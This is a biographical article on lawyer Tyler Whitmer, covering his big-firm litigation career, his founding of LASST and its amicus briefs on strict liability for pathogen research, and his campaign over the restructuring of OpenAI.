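# Tyler Whitmer: from commercial litigation to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

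## Law firm career and first public writing, to 2022

Tyler Whitmer is an American lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) in 2024, after about 16 years at large law firms. The nonprofit uses US courts and public advocacy to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI and biotechnology. Whitmer also co-wrote the open letters that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the charitable mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, during its corporate restructuring. His career is an early attempt to apply the methods of commercial litigation, which settles business disputes in court, to AI safety.

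Following that work requires a few legal terms. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to provide documents and testimony. An amicus brief is a written argument to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the interest of someone else or of a charity's purpose. A state's attorney general, its chief law officer, also holds charities to their stated purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Whitmer explained on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Delaware law requires this balancing even if the company copies a charity's mission word for word (*Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*).

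### Quinn Emanuel

Whitmer earned his law degree at the University of Texas and spent nearly all of his time in private practice at Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, a large international litigation firm. He first worked in Los Angeles, where ABI's *In re Lehman Bros. Holdings* lists him among the firm's lawyers. By the end of 2014 he was in the New York office, and JD Journal's *Quinn Emanuel Elects 11 New Partners Across the Globe* (2014) gives January 1, 2015 as the date he became a partner. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), which announces a talk at Harvard, includes a speaker biography that says he spent more than 15 years at the firm, as an associate and then a partner. In 2022 he put his time at big firms at roughly 16 years, so he may have spent about a year elsewhere. Neither biography names an earlier firm or gives the year of his degree.

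Whitmer described the practice in November 2022. Much of it was plaintiff-side work after corporate failures, for clients trying to recover their losses from parties that were still solvent. Early on he worked on litigation about deceptive lending practices at Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001. He then spent most of a decade on suits that creditors of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, brought against the largest banks. He also worked on the Federal Housing Finance Agency's litigation against banks, which the agency brought after taking over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The counsel list in the Lehman case supports his account of that work, but he is the only source for the Enron and housing-agency work.

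In that case Quinn Emanuel represented the official committee of Lehman's unsecured creditors (those who held no collateral) against JPMorgan. JPMorgan was one of the clearing banks Lehman relied on for short-term cash, and by Quinn Emanuel's own account no other bank had as much power over whether Lehman survived. The creditors' side argued that JPMorgan used that power in Lehman's last days to extract $8.6 billion in collateral, so that it would be paid ahead of everyone else. JPMorgan counterclaimed that Lehman had tricked it into continuing to lend. An assessment quoted by Mondaq called one of the creditors' theories "colorable" (plausible enough to bring) though not strong. On September 30, 2015, five years after the suit began, a federal district court decided much of it in JPMorgan's favor (McGuireWoods, *JPMorgan Scores Major Victory in Ongoing Lehman Bankruptcy*, 2015).

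The ResCap mortgage litigation, one of three matters in Law360's *Tyler Whitmer (New York, NY)*, went much better for the plaintiff. Residential Funding Company bought home loans, bundled them into securities and sold those to investors. The lenders that supplied the loans had made detailed promises about their quality, and the company repeated many of those promises to its own buyers. From 2007 investors and others sued it for tens of billions of dollars, alleging that it had misrepresented the loans. A bankruptcy settlement resolved those claims and set up the ResCap Liquidating Trust to turn the company's remaining assets into cash for the claimants. One of the main assets was the right to sue the original lenders, whose contracts required them to cover losses caused by their defective loans.

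Quinn Emanuel was again on the plaintiff's side, representing the trust. The trust hired the firm in early 2014 to pursue nearly 100 of these claims, which were by then spread among dozens of judges in five jurisdictions, according to Quinn Emanuel's *$1.4 Billion Recovery for ResCap* (2021). The firm consolidated the cases before one primary judge. It then re-examined tens of thousands of mortgages, conducted hundreds of depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) and worked through reports from dozens of experts on subjects such as statistical sampling and property appraisal. Nearly every defendant settled, and only two cases went to trial.

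The first was against the lender Home Loan Center. The jury heard 29 witnesses between October 15 and November 7, 2018, as the judge recorded in *In Re* (Nelson, 2019). The firm's own memorandum puts the trial in 2019, but the court's date is more reliable. The jury awarded $28.7 million, as Scurria (2018) reported in *ResCap Bankruptcy Trust Nets First Jury Verdict*, and legal fees, costs and interest later brought the judgment to nearly $70 million. In the second case the trust won its whole claim of $5.4 million, and the judge then awarded attorneys' fees of almost three times that amount. Litigation on this scale can cost more than the sum in dispute, which matters for what Whitmer wrote after leaving the firm.

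Whitmer's share of the ResCap work is unclear. The minutes for the day of the verdict, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *In re* (2018), list eleven lawyers for the trust, but not Whitmer. The dates on the Law360 listing don't clarify it either, because they appear to be filing dates. The ResCap date is December 12, 2013, before the trust hired Quinn Emanuel, and the date for a suit by Vanguard funds against Citibank is in 2003, about three years before Whitmer's career began by his own count. A second listing, Law360's *Tyler G. Whitmer (Los Angeles, CA)*, covers 11 matters, including an antitrust suit against BASF Metals from 2015 and two suits over crypto tokens from April 2020. It doesn't show which side the firm represented in any of them, so it doesn't establish that Whitmer always acted for plaintiffs.

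### Leaving the firm

In 2022 Whitmer resigned from the partnership to take some time off. He had long considered himself close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. He preferred the term "EA-adjacent." After resigning, he spent several months meeting lawyers and other mid-career people in the movement, and helped with a few projects led by others.

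Whitmer has made few public remarks about why someone might want to leave a large firm. The clearest is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he wondered how many young lawyers realize how little say they have over their work. He wrote that junior associates at most big US firms do not choose their cases, and neither do many junior partners, so joining such a firm "is often itself the decision to represent morally compromised clients," though he added that this is not always so. He was writing about the structure of the profession, named no client, and did not give this as his reason for resigning.

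On November 2, 2022, Whitmer learned that the FTX Future Fund would pay for one of his projects. The fund was the grant-making arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among effective altruism's biggest donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Whitmer wrote that he no longer expected to receive the money and was upset and sad about it. He could do some of the project by donating his time, but some of it needed funding.

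### The case for silence

Later that month Whitmer published what he called his first real post on the forum. Many readers were frustrated that prominent people in the movement, some of whom ran organizations that had taken FTX money, were saying so little about the collapse. Whitmer thought the most likely explanation was that their lawyers had told them to keep quiet. He thought the advice was sound and that nobody should infer anything else from the silence. He was writing from experience and had done no research. He said he knew nothing about FTX beyond the public record and was not acting as anyone's lawyer.

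His first reason was the cost of being a witness, even a blameless one. Even cheap lawyers charge hundreds of dollars an hour, often billed in six-minute units. A witness needs one for many hours to help produce documents and prepare for questioning by another well-paid lawyer, who may be hostile. In a bankruptcy as large as FTX's, many lawyers would be reading nearly everything that anyone connected with the company had said, including in private conversations, and comparing each new statement with the rest.

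Memory makes this worse, because Whitmer had found that even his smartest clients struggled to separate what they knew before a dispute began from what they learned later from the press. Someone can therefore make a true statement about what they know today and appear to have known it months or years earlier. This is the least obvious of his points and probably the strongest, because the timing of knowledge can decide who has to pay in a case like this. A bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover money the company paid out before it failed. Another lawyer in the discussion pointed out that the law protects some later recipients of such money only if they did not know the payment was open to challenge.

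The other reasons concern people besides the speaker. A usefully detailed account would have to describe what others did, and a careful reader could often identify them even if the speaker left out their names. An innocent mistake could make a bystander a target. Mistakes also confuse the record and lead lawyers to waste time on false leads. The estate pays the lawyers and other professionals who administer a bankruptcy, so every hour they waste leaves less for the creditors, who in this case were largely FTX's customers. Whitmer expected the story to come out through the courts anyway, slowly and imperfectly.

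### Habryka's sum

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the post had the usual defect of legal advice: it listed risks without estimating them. He supplied an estimate of his own. Suppose that fewer than 10% of the movement's leaders who wrote publicly about FTX would end up with any substantial part in the proceedings. Suppose also that taking part costs about $10,000 in legal fees and five days of five hours each. The expected cost of speaking is then

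0.1 × $10,000 + 0.1 × 25 hours = $1,000 + 2.5 hours.

Habryka thought most leaders would gladly pay that to speak openly. He said he was not a lawyer and might be badly wrong, and he asked for a legal analysis that estimated the cost properly.

Whitmer called the estimate "a helping hand, not pushback" and accepted it as a floor. He thought its numbers were too low, but by less than a factor of ten. They applied only to an individual witness who faced no liability. An organization might have orders of magnitude more documents to review, several employees to prepare as witnesses, and confidential legal advice to protect in the process. The estimate also left out stress, which he took seriously. He wrote that the legal system causes a great deal of suffering and does almost nothing about it. It also omitted the effects on other people and on the proceedings, which had taken up most of his post.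 He doubted that anyone could put numbers on those effects but was happy to be proven wrong.

Whitmer's answer to another commenter points to a weakness in Habryka's estimate. Asked whether more than 90% of the legal risk already existed before FTX fell, he said that this was probably true of liability but was not true of the burden of being a witness. Loose talk after the fact can turn a near-zero chance of involvement into a near certainty, even for someone the speaker merely mentions. If speaking makes involvement certain, Habryka's figures give $10,000 and 25 hours, ten times his result. Many leaders might still accept that, but a person named in someone else's statement would bear the same burden without having chosen it.

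A researcher whom Habryka paid went through the main Enron criminal trial and found no witness who resembled a charity leader with FTX money. The witnesses had worked for Enron or its auditor, or were experts, investigators and others who had volunteered. The lawyer who had raised the point about recovering payments replied that criminal trials were the wrong place to look. A prosecutor has to prove only the offenses charged, whereas a bankruptcy trustee goes after money wherever it went. The trustee for the victims of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud had filed about 1,000 civil suits, and his firm had run up $1.4 billion in fees.

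Whitmer then offered some estimates, with low confidence. An outsider who received a demand for documents might spend between $10,000 and $100,000 answering it. An organization that the estate was already suing might spend several hundred thousand dollars, and a public statement could add 10 to 25% to that. On those guesses, Habryka's figure is about right for a person with little involvement and far too low for an organization that had taken large grants. Whitmer suggested the fee applications that lawyers file in bankruptcy courts as a starting point for better figures, but advised against the exercise because it would take many hours and was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

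Habryka objected that anyone who calls silence sound advice is claiming that its benefits exceed its costs, and should be able to give at least a rough range. He also thought the costs of silence were larger, because people across the movement would spend years anxious about what they could not discuss. Whitmer agreed that speaking out had benefits, including for the mental health of those who wanted to speak, but still thought the harms outweighed them.

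Habryka and Whitmer's underlying disagreement was about whether public statements help a court find the truth. Habryka assumed that accurate information leads to better decisions, and he offered to bet at long odds that FTX's creditors would want people to talk. Whitmer expected statements made outside the court process to produce more confusion than clarity. He wrote that testimony has problems too, but is at least structured and under oath. Neither produced evidence on the point. Habryka was relying on a general principle and Whitmer on more than 15 years of watching similar cases, and Whitmer admitted to being "a little miffed" when Habryka called that experience a guess. Whitmer said he would take the other side of the bet, but he could not think of a wager that would settle the question and offered to buy Habryka a beer instead.

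Some commenters worried that the people who knew most about FTX could hardly help reform the institutions they ran if they had to stay silent for five to seven years. Whitmer suggested working from the facts that the courts and the press would gradually establish, so that nobody with legal exposure had to say anything more. He labeled this idea very off-the-cuff, but he called the subject "super critical" and wanted to see hard work on it soon.

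## Founding LASST and the first court briefs, 2022 to 2024

After FTX collapsed, Whitmer became general counsel (the chief in-house lawyer) of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruism organizations. He expected a short, part-time job, but it became full-time and lasted a year. He left in December 2023 and began setting up LASST. In his profile on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, he wrote that he wanted "to leverage my litigation experience to mitigate global catastrophic risks."

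In the same profile, he said he had left Quinn Emanuel because he reconsidered his work during the pandemic lockdown and decided he wanted something more meaningful. He did not explain there why he chose AI and biotechnology. The most likely influence, though this is an inference, is effective altruism, whose members have long ranked advanced AI and engineered pandemics among the gravest dangers to humanity. In a job advertisement, *Lawyer* (2026), LASST says it works on these risks because preventing man-made pandemics and AI-induced catastrophes is vital if people everywhere are to live fulfilling lives.

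### Why go to court

LASST is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It argues that gaps in regulation justify going to court. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about its first project, LASST applied this argument to research on pathogens that could start a pandemic, including those that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent.

In 2024, the main federal policy on such enhanced pathogens covered only research that federal agencies funded or sponsored, and it had no outside inspections. A second federal program covered private laboratories, but it applied only to a list of known organisms and toxins. The government updated the list every two years, so a newly engineered virus might not be on it. LASST concluded that the only legal check on most privately funded work of this kind was the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. The relevant part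 is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping tort law available, but it doesn't justify expecting much from tort law. Damages come after the harm, and a laboratory will fear them only if it expects someone to trace an outbreak back to it. The losses from a pandemic would also far exceed what any laboratory owns. Regulation can stop an experiment before it starts, but LASST argues that private laboratories faced very little of it.

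An amicus brief is a cheap way for a small organization to take part in a court case. The organization needs no client with a claim and avoids the document review and witness questioning that the ResCap cases required. Judges may refuse to accept the brief or ignore it, but if they adopt even a sentence of it, later courts may follow that sentence. LASST has used amicus briefs for AI as well as biology, and helped write one in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.

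LASST tracks court cases on AI and biosafety to find ones where a brief could matter. One case it follows is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. The question is whether the supplier of such software can be liable along with the employers that use it. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the suit proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. LASST loosely describes this as a holding on "deployer liability for the actions of AI agents," but the judge used "agent" to refer to Workday, in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

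Another is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. One question in the case is whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage. The judges in both cases let the plaintiffs continue but did not find either company liable.

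LASST also files public records requests under state laws and the federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. These requests partially substitute for discovery when an organization is not suing anyone. They cover only records that governments hold, so they reveal little about a private laboratory or AI company that has no dealings with government. LASST uses the results and its other factual research to prepare for possible impact litigation, meaning lawsuits chosen to change law or practice beyond the parties involved.

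### The McKinniss brief

The pathogen project grew out of lawsuits alleging that the COVID-19 virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. LASST takes no formal position on the pandemic's origin, though it considers a laboratory leak a credible theory. It said that politics or hostility to vaccines seemed to drive some of the litigation, and described itself as pro-vaccine and politically independent. Its stated aim was to influence the judges' reasoning, whichever side won.

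*McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance* began in October 2022 in Rockland County, New York. Most of the plaintiffs represented the estates of people who had died. They sued EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from animals to people, along with its president, Peter Daszak, the virologist Ralph Baric and others. EcoHealth had received a five-year grant from the National Institutes of Health in 2014 and, with the agency's approval, had passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute. The plaintiffs alleged that Daszak and Baric had enhanced a bat virus there and negligently released it. Judge Sherri Eisenpress dismissed all thirteen claims in September 2023. In the New York Supreme Court, Rockland County's *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024), the judge refused to reopen the case. (In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

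LASST was concerned with one of those claims, strict liability. Most injury suits require proof that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The textbook example is blasting with dynamite. New York judges weigh six factors in deciding whether an activity qualifies:

- how high the risk of harm is
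- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

No single factor is decisive.

Judge Eisenpress found that laboratory accidents are rare, that a laboratory is an appropriate place for research, and that reasonable care can control the risks. The judge also found that coronavirus research is extremely valuable and that no risks outweigh its value. LASST objected that much of this reasoning concerned "scientific research" in general. A later court could read it to mean that strict liability never applies to research, even to an experiment that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily.

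In its brief, LASST argued that accidents are more common than people assume and that advancing technology is making them more likely. It also argued that an accident with one of these pathogens could cause a catastrophic pandemic, and that the dangers of some of this research almost certainly outweigh its benefits. It asked the appeals court to let future judges decide each case on the specific research involved.

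Quinn Emanuel, Whitmer's old firm, represented LASST without charge. Three experts joined the brief: the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the molecular biologist Alina Chan and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. On the forum, Whitmer has called coalitions of people willing to speak to courts "vital" and said their benefits compound over time. The brief relied heavily on the final report of a task force organized by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which LASST considered as close to a consensus as the subject allows. All three experts had served on that task force, so their support for the report is less independent than it might seem.

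LASST itself would apply strict liability only when scientists study these pathogens at an inappropriate biosafety level, meaning with weaker containment than the pathogen calls for. This spares well-run laboratories, but it does not fit the six factors well. Choosing inadequate containment sounds like carelessness, which ordinary negligence law already covers. If better containment would have removed most of the danger, the third factor also counts against strict liability. LASST could reply that no factor is decisive and that even a small remaining chance of a pandemic is an enormous risk, but that argument would apply to properly contained work too.

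### What the courts did

In March 2025, four judges of the New York Appellate Division denied LASST and the three experts permission to file the brief in *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), so the court never took up these arguments from LASST. The judges had received papers opposing the request and gave no reasons for denying it. Their order did not decide the appeal itself.

By then a federal judge had already quoted the McKinniss ruling in another case. Susan Heath, a Colorado woman whose husband had died after contracting COVID-19, had sued EcoHealth in federal court in New York, alleging that more than $76,000 of its grant money was allocated to the Wuhan institute in 2019. Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed the suit in December 2024, mainly because EcoHealth had funded the institute without controlling it. This was hard for Heath to dispute because her own complaint alleged that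 EcoHealth had no oversight of the laboratories. LASST had feared that other courts would repeat Eisenpress's statements that laboratory accidents are rare and that a laboratory is an appropriate place for research, and Rochon also quoted them when discussing strict liability.

Eric Alexander (2025) welcomed the decision on a blog about drug and medical device law, writing that its reasoning "supports rejecting other attempts to impose liability related to research activities," including some where the defendant was less remote from the injury. This is one lawyer's opinion, but it shows that LASST's concern about a broad reading had some basis.

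LASST took part in Heath's appeal as an amicus, with Lipsitch and Lentzos and again with Quinn Emanuel as counsel. This time the court's decision, the Second Circuit's *Heath v. EcoHealth All* (2025), names LASST, but the judges did not discuss its arguments. They upheld the dismissal in September 2025, partly on the narrow ground that Heath had plausibly alleged only that EcoHealth funded coronavirus research in general. He had not alleged that the money went to gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways expected to make it more transmissible or virulent. The judges also relied on the "common usage and value to the community" of biomedical research, which is nearly as broad as the language LASST had objected to in *McKinniss*. The decision was a summary order, which sets no precedent, so its wording matters less. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2026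 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

Later that September, a different state appeals panel came closer to what LASST wanted. The plaintiffs in the New York Appellate Division's *Jenny Golden, etc., et al. v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc., et al* had alleged that EcoHealth funded gain-of-function work in Wuhan. The judges wrote that the issue was "not whether the virus itself is dangerous" but whether each defendant's own conduct was abnormally dangerous, and they concluded that funding research without controlling the laboratory was not. On that reasoning, a plaintiff could still argue for strict liability against a laboratory that ran the experiments itself. The opinion does not mention LASST, so there is no sign that its work influenced the result. In May 2026, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth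 Alliance Inc* (2026).

### The risk to useful research

Several of the judges worried that liability would hinder science. In *McKinniss*, Eisenpress counted more than 770 million potential plaintiffs and warned that recognizing a duty to the plaintiffs would discourage research needed to prevent or cure future pandemics. Another judge dismissed a similar suit in *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2023) because the plaintiffs had no more connection to EcoHealth than anyone else on Earth. Alexander argued that holding a partial funder liable would have "a terrible chilling effect on research."

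Many virologists think the existing safeguards are strong. In *Virology under the Microscope*, they defended gain-of-function experiments as a valuable way to answer essential questions, and wrote that the vast majority of virology experiments could not increase a pathogen's pandemic potential. They said the rare ones that could were subject to stringent government oversight and checks by scientific publishers. They agreed that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits and that mechanisms should exist to prevent such experiments, but they were discussing regulation, not lawsuits.

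LASST says it wants to discourage only unreasonably dangerous work. It supports basic research, which it credits with vaccines and treatments, and asks judges to look at the facts of each project. This answers Alexander's objection fairly well, because LASST's proposal concerns the people who carry out dangerous experiments, whereas he was defending an organization that had passed on part of a grant. On oversight, LASST replies to the virologists that the federal rules miss most privately funded work.

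Its answer is weaker on the uncertainty that case-by-case judgment creates. Before an experiment, a laboratory would have to decide whether its containment was appropriate, knowing that a court might disagree years later, after an outbreak. Some scientists would improve their containment, as LASST wants, but others might drop useful projects that a court would have found safe. LASST offered no estimate of how many would do either.

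## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

LASST aimed its campaign over OpenAI mostly at the attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, rather than at judges as in the pathogen cases. OpenAI is a Delaware charity with assets in California, so both could hold it to its charitable purpose.

### OpenAI's old structure and its plan

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, but by 2019 it wanted billions for computing power and staff. To take money from investors, it created a for-profit subsidiary, which later became a limited liability company (LLC).

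The owners of an LLC can write most of its rules themselves, and OpenAI used that freedom to protect its mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) lists the safeguards. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. AGI would belong to the nonprofit too, and Microsoft, a major investor, would have no rights to it. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious rival project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

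In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the LLC into a PBC that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

### The April letter

LASST helped write a brief for Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, in *Musk v. Altman*, the suit in which Musk tried to block the restructuring. It is unclear how much Whitmer himself contributed to the brief.

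His role in Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed OpenAI's plans from April 2025, is better documented. The author note to *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, an article he wrote with the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff, calls him one of the organizers of the coalition's open letter, dated April 17. He was one of the letter's three main authors, along with Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode. The signers included former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Fortune reported that the group also sent the letter to the nonprofit's board.

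The letter's central claim was that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI goes well, whoever builds it. The writers argued that controlling a leading AI company serves that mission directly, and that no sale price could buy the nonprofit comparable influence. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. OpenAI had said that investors wanted a simpler capital structure, but the writers replied that it had not explained why this required ending nonprofit control. They asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring.

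They also listed reported lapses by OpenAI, such as rushed safety testing and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. These all happened under the structure the signers wanted to keep, which is a reason to doubt how much it protected anyone. The writers anticipated this objection in a footnote, arguing that the old structure gave the attorneys general a commitment to enforce. The remedy they proposed was to enforce it, which works only if the attorneys general are willing to act.

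NBC DFW carried a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the changes would strengthen the nonprofit and give the business a structure similar to those of competitors such as Anthropic and xAI.

### Who holds the lever

On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all, but the LLC would still become a PBC. Whitmer thought the press was overstating the importance of the change. On May 15 he published a second letter with Hedley, Dorff, Vivian Dong of LASST and Nathan Calvin of Encode. OpenAI had not said publicly what "control" would mean, so Not For Private Gain (2025) examined what Delaware law would provide by default.

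The argument begins with the directors' duties. The LLC had to put the mission first, whereas a PBC's directors must weigh that mission against profit, whether the nonprofit or investors appointed them. If the nonprofit fired a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might make the same choice.

The nonprofit would also have less power. As the LLC's manager, it could give orders, whereas a controlling shareholder elects the directors, can sometimes remove them, and votes on major transactions, but does not run the company. Whitmer said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the nonprofit would go from having its own hand on the lever to only getting to "decide whose hand is on the lever."

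Finally, the attorneys general would lose direct oversight of OpenAI's business, which they had only because a charity managed it. If a PBC neglected its public benefit, only its larger shareholders could sue. Delaware had passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier, and Whitmer said there was no reported case of a shareholder winning a suit to enforce a company's public benefit.

That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how many shareholders tried. Whitmer's better reason was the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts usually defer to a board's decisions. But the same deference could protect a PBC board that held back a profitable model for safety. If the nonprofit chose directors well, they might therefore serve the mission in practice, though Whitmer worried that nobody could make them do so.

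He gave the example of a model that appears unsafe and is about to be released. Under the LLC, the nonprofit could order the company to stop. If the nonprofit's board did nothing, the attorneys general could enforce the board's duty to the mission. Under a standard PBC, the nonprofit would have to hope that the directors it had elected would stop the release. It might be able to replace them, but the new directors would still have to consider what a delay would cost shareholders. It could also sue, but the case might take years, and the model would already be in use.

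The letter asked the attorneys general to require two things:

1. The PBC's certificate of incorporation, its public founding document, should say that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders.
2. Someone should be able to enforce that duty. Either the nonprofit should keep at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire directors and executives, or the certificate should create an outside enforcer as strong and independent as the attorneys general.

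On the podcast, Whitmer was more cautious about the first request. A certificate cannot contradict Delaware's statute, so some balancing would have to remain. He thought the certificate could still put "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially on questions such as the safety of a new model. He added that he was not a corporate lawyer, that there was little case law, and that shareholders could challenge whatever OpenAI wrote.

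### OpenAI's case

Also on May 15, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta in reply to a separate petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) begins with the cost of competing. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because it could not offer ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a restructuring. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

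Whitmer later said that OpenAI had not seemed to have much trouble raising money or hiring, though he lacked the information to be sure. Even if OpenAI was right about investors, that would only be a reason to offer them ordinary shares. The nonprofit would not necessarily have had to give up control, and OpenAI's change of plan on May 5 suggests that it did not have to.

The lawyers were more specific about control than OpenAI had been in public. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change of mission. This met part of the coalition's second request. But the lawyers also confirmed the first step of Whitmer's argument, that the PBC's directors would have a duty to balance competing interests.

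### The October 2025 settlement

Bonta's office reached a written agreement with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The California Department of Justice (2025) published the agreement, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar commitments. The main terms are:

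- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can halt the release of a model even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The nonprofit holds special "Class N" shares. They give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them, and a veto over changes to the mission.
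- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The California agreement does not include the financial terms. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI did not disclose how many shares. Whitmer explained on 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology, now including any AGI, until 2032.

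Under this structure, the SSC could stop the release of an unsafe model. On safety, the settlement excludes shareholders' interests altogether, which is more than Whitmer had thought possible in May. That clause might still be open to challenge, given how little case law he had found. The coalition's first request failed outside safety and security, and the directors can weigh profit against the mission on matters such as lobbying.

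The second request was more successful. The nonprofit can fire the PBC's directors, but so can shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. Other shareholders also cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company like this. He thought the deal was meant to give the SSC a "pretty active role". Whitmer was less sure that the committee would use its powers. He worried that its four part-time members would face heavy commercial pressure without staff of their own. All but the chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The coalition added that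 the warrant could bias the committee toward speed, because the nonprofit gets the extra shares only if the company grows quickly enough.

### Whitmer's verdict

Whitmer judged the result against the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's structure before that plan, and what OpenAI had promised to be when it was founded. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, which covers the first two.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
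|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | Minority shareholder | Approves safety decisions and appoints directors |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9 to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

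Whitmer had no doubt the outcome was better than the December plan. It was worse on paper than the earlier structure, but he thought there was a reasonable case that it was better in practice. A year before, it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were watching OpenAI at all, but now they met with it regularly and had specific terms to enforce.

Whitmer called the restructuring "a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been. The largest loss was the nonprofit's exclusive control of AGI. OpenAI had let investors in to pay for its mission, and Whitmer thought their profits had become partly an end in themselves. Speaking only for himself, he said it would have been better to hold OpenAI to its original design, though he acknowledged that the design might have been naive.

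He also raised the possibility, without claiming to know, that the December plan was an opening bid, made so that any retreat from it would look like a victory. Comparing the outcome with the earlier structure is more useful than comparing it with the December plan, because the earlier structure was what the attorneys general had been in a position to defend. That comparison is also the hardest to make, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of the warrant or the details of the old profit caps.

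Asked why the attorneys general had not demanded more, Whitmer cited political pressure and OpenAI's size. He also mentioned press reports of an implied threat that the company would leave California. The first term of the California agreement keeps both headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties.

### Who deserves credit

Whitmer thought outside pressure had "helped a lot." He said it encouraged the attorneys general to take on a powerful company and gave their staff context about AI that they might otherwise have lacked. As a small sign of influence, he noted that one of the agreements included "primacy," a nonstandard term that the coalition had used in its advocacy.

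The word is weak evidence. It is not in the California agreement, and although the Delaware Department of Justice used it in its announcement, OpenAI had used it on its own website by 2023, in a passage that the May letter quoted.

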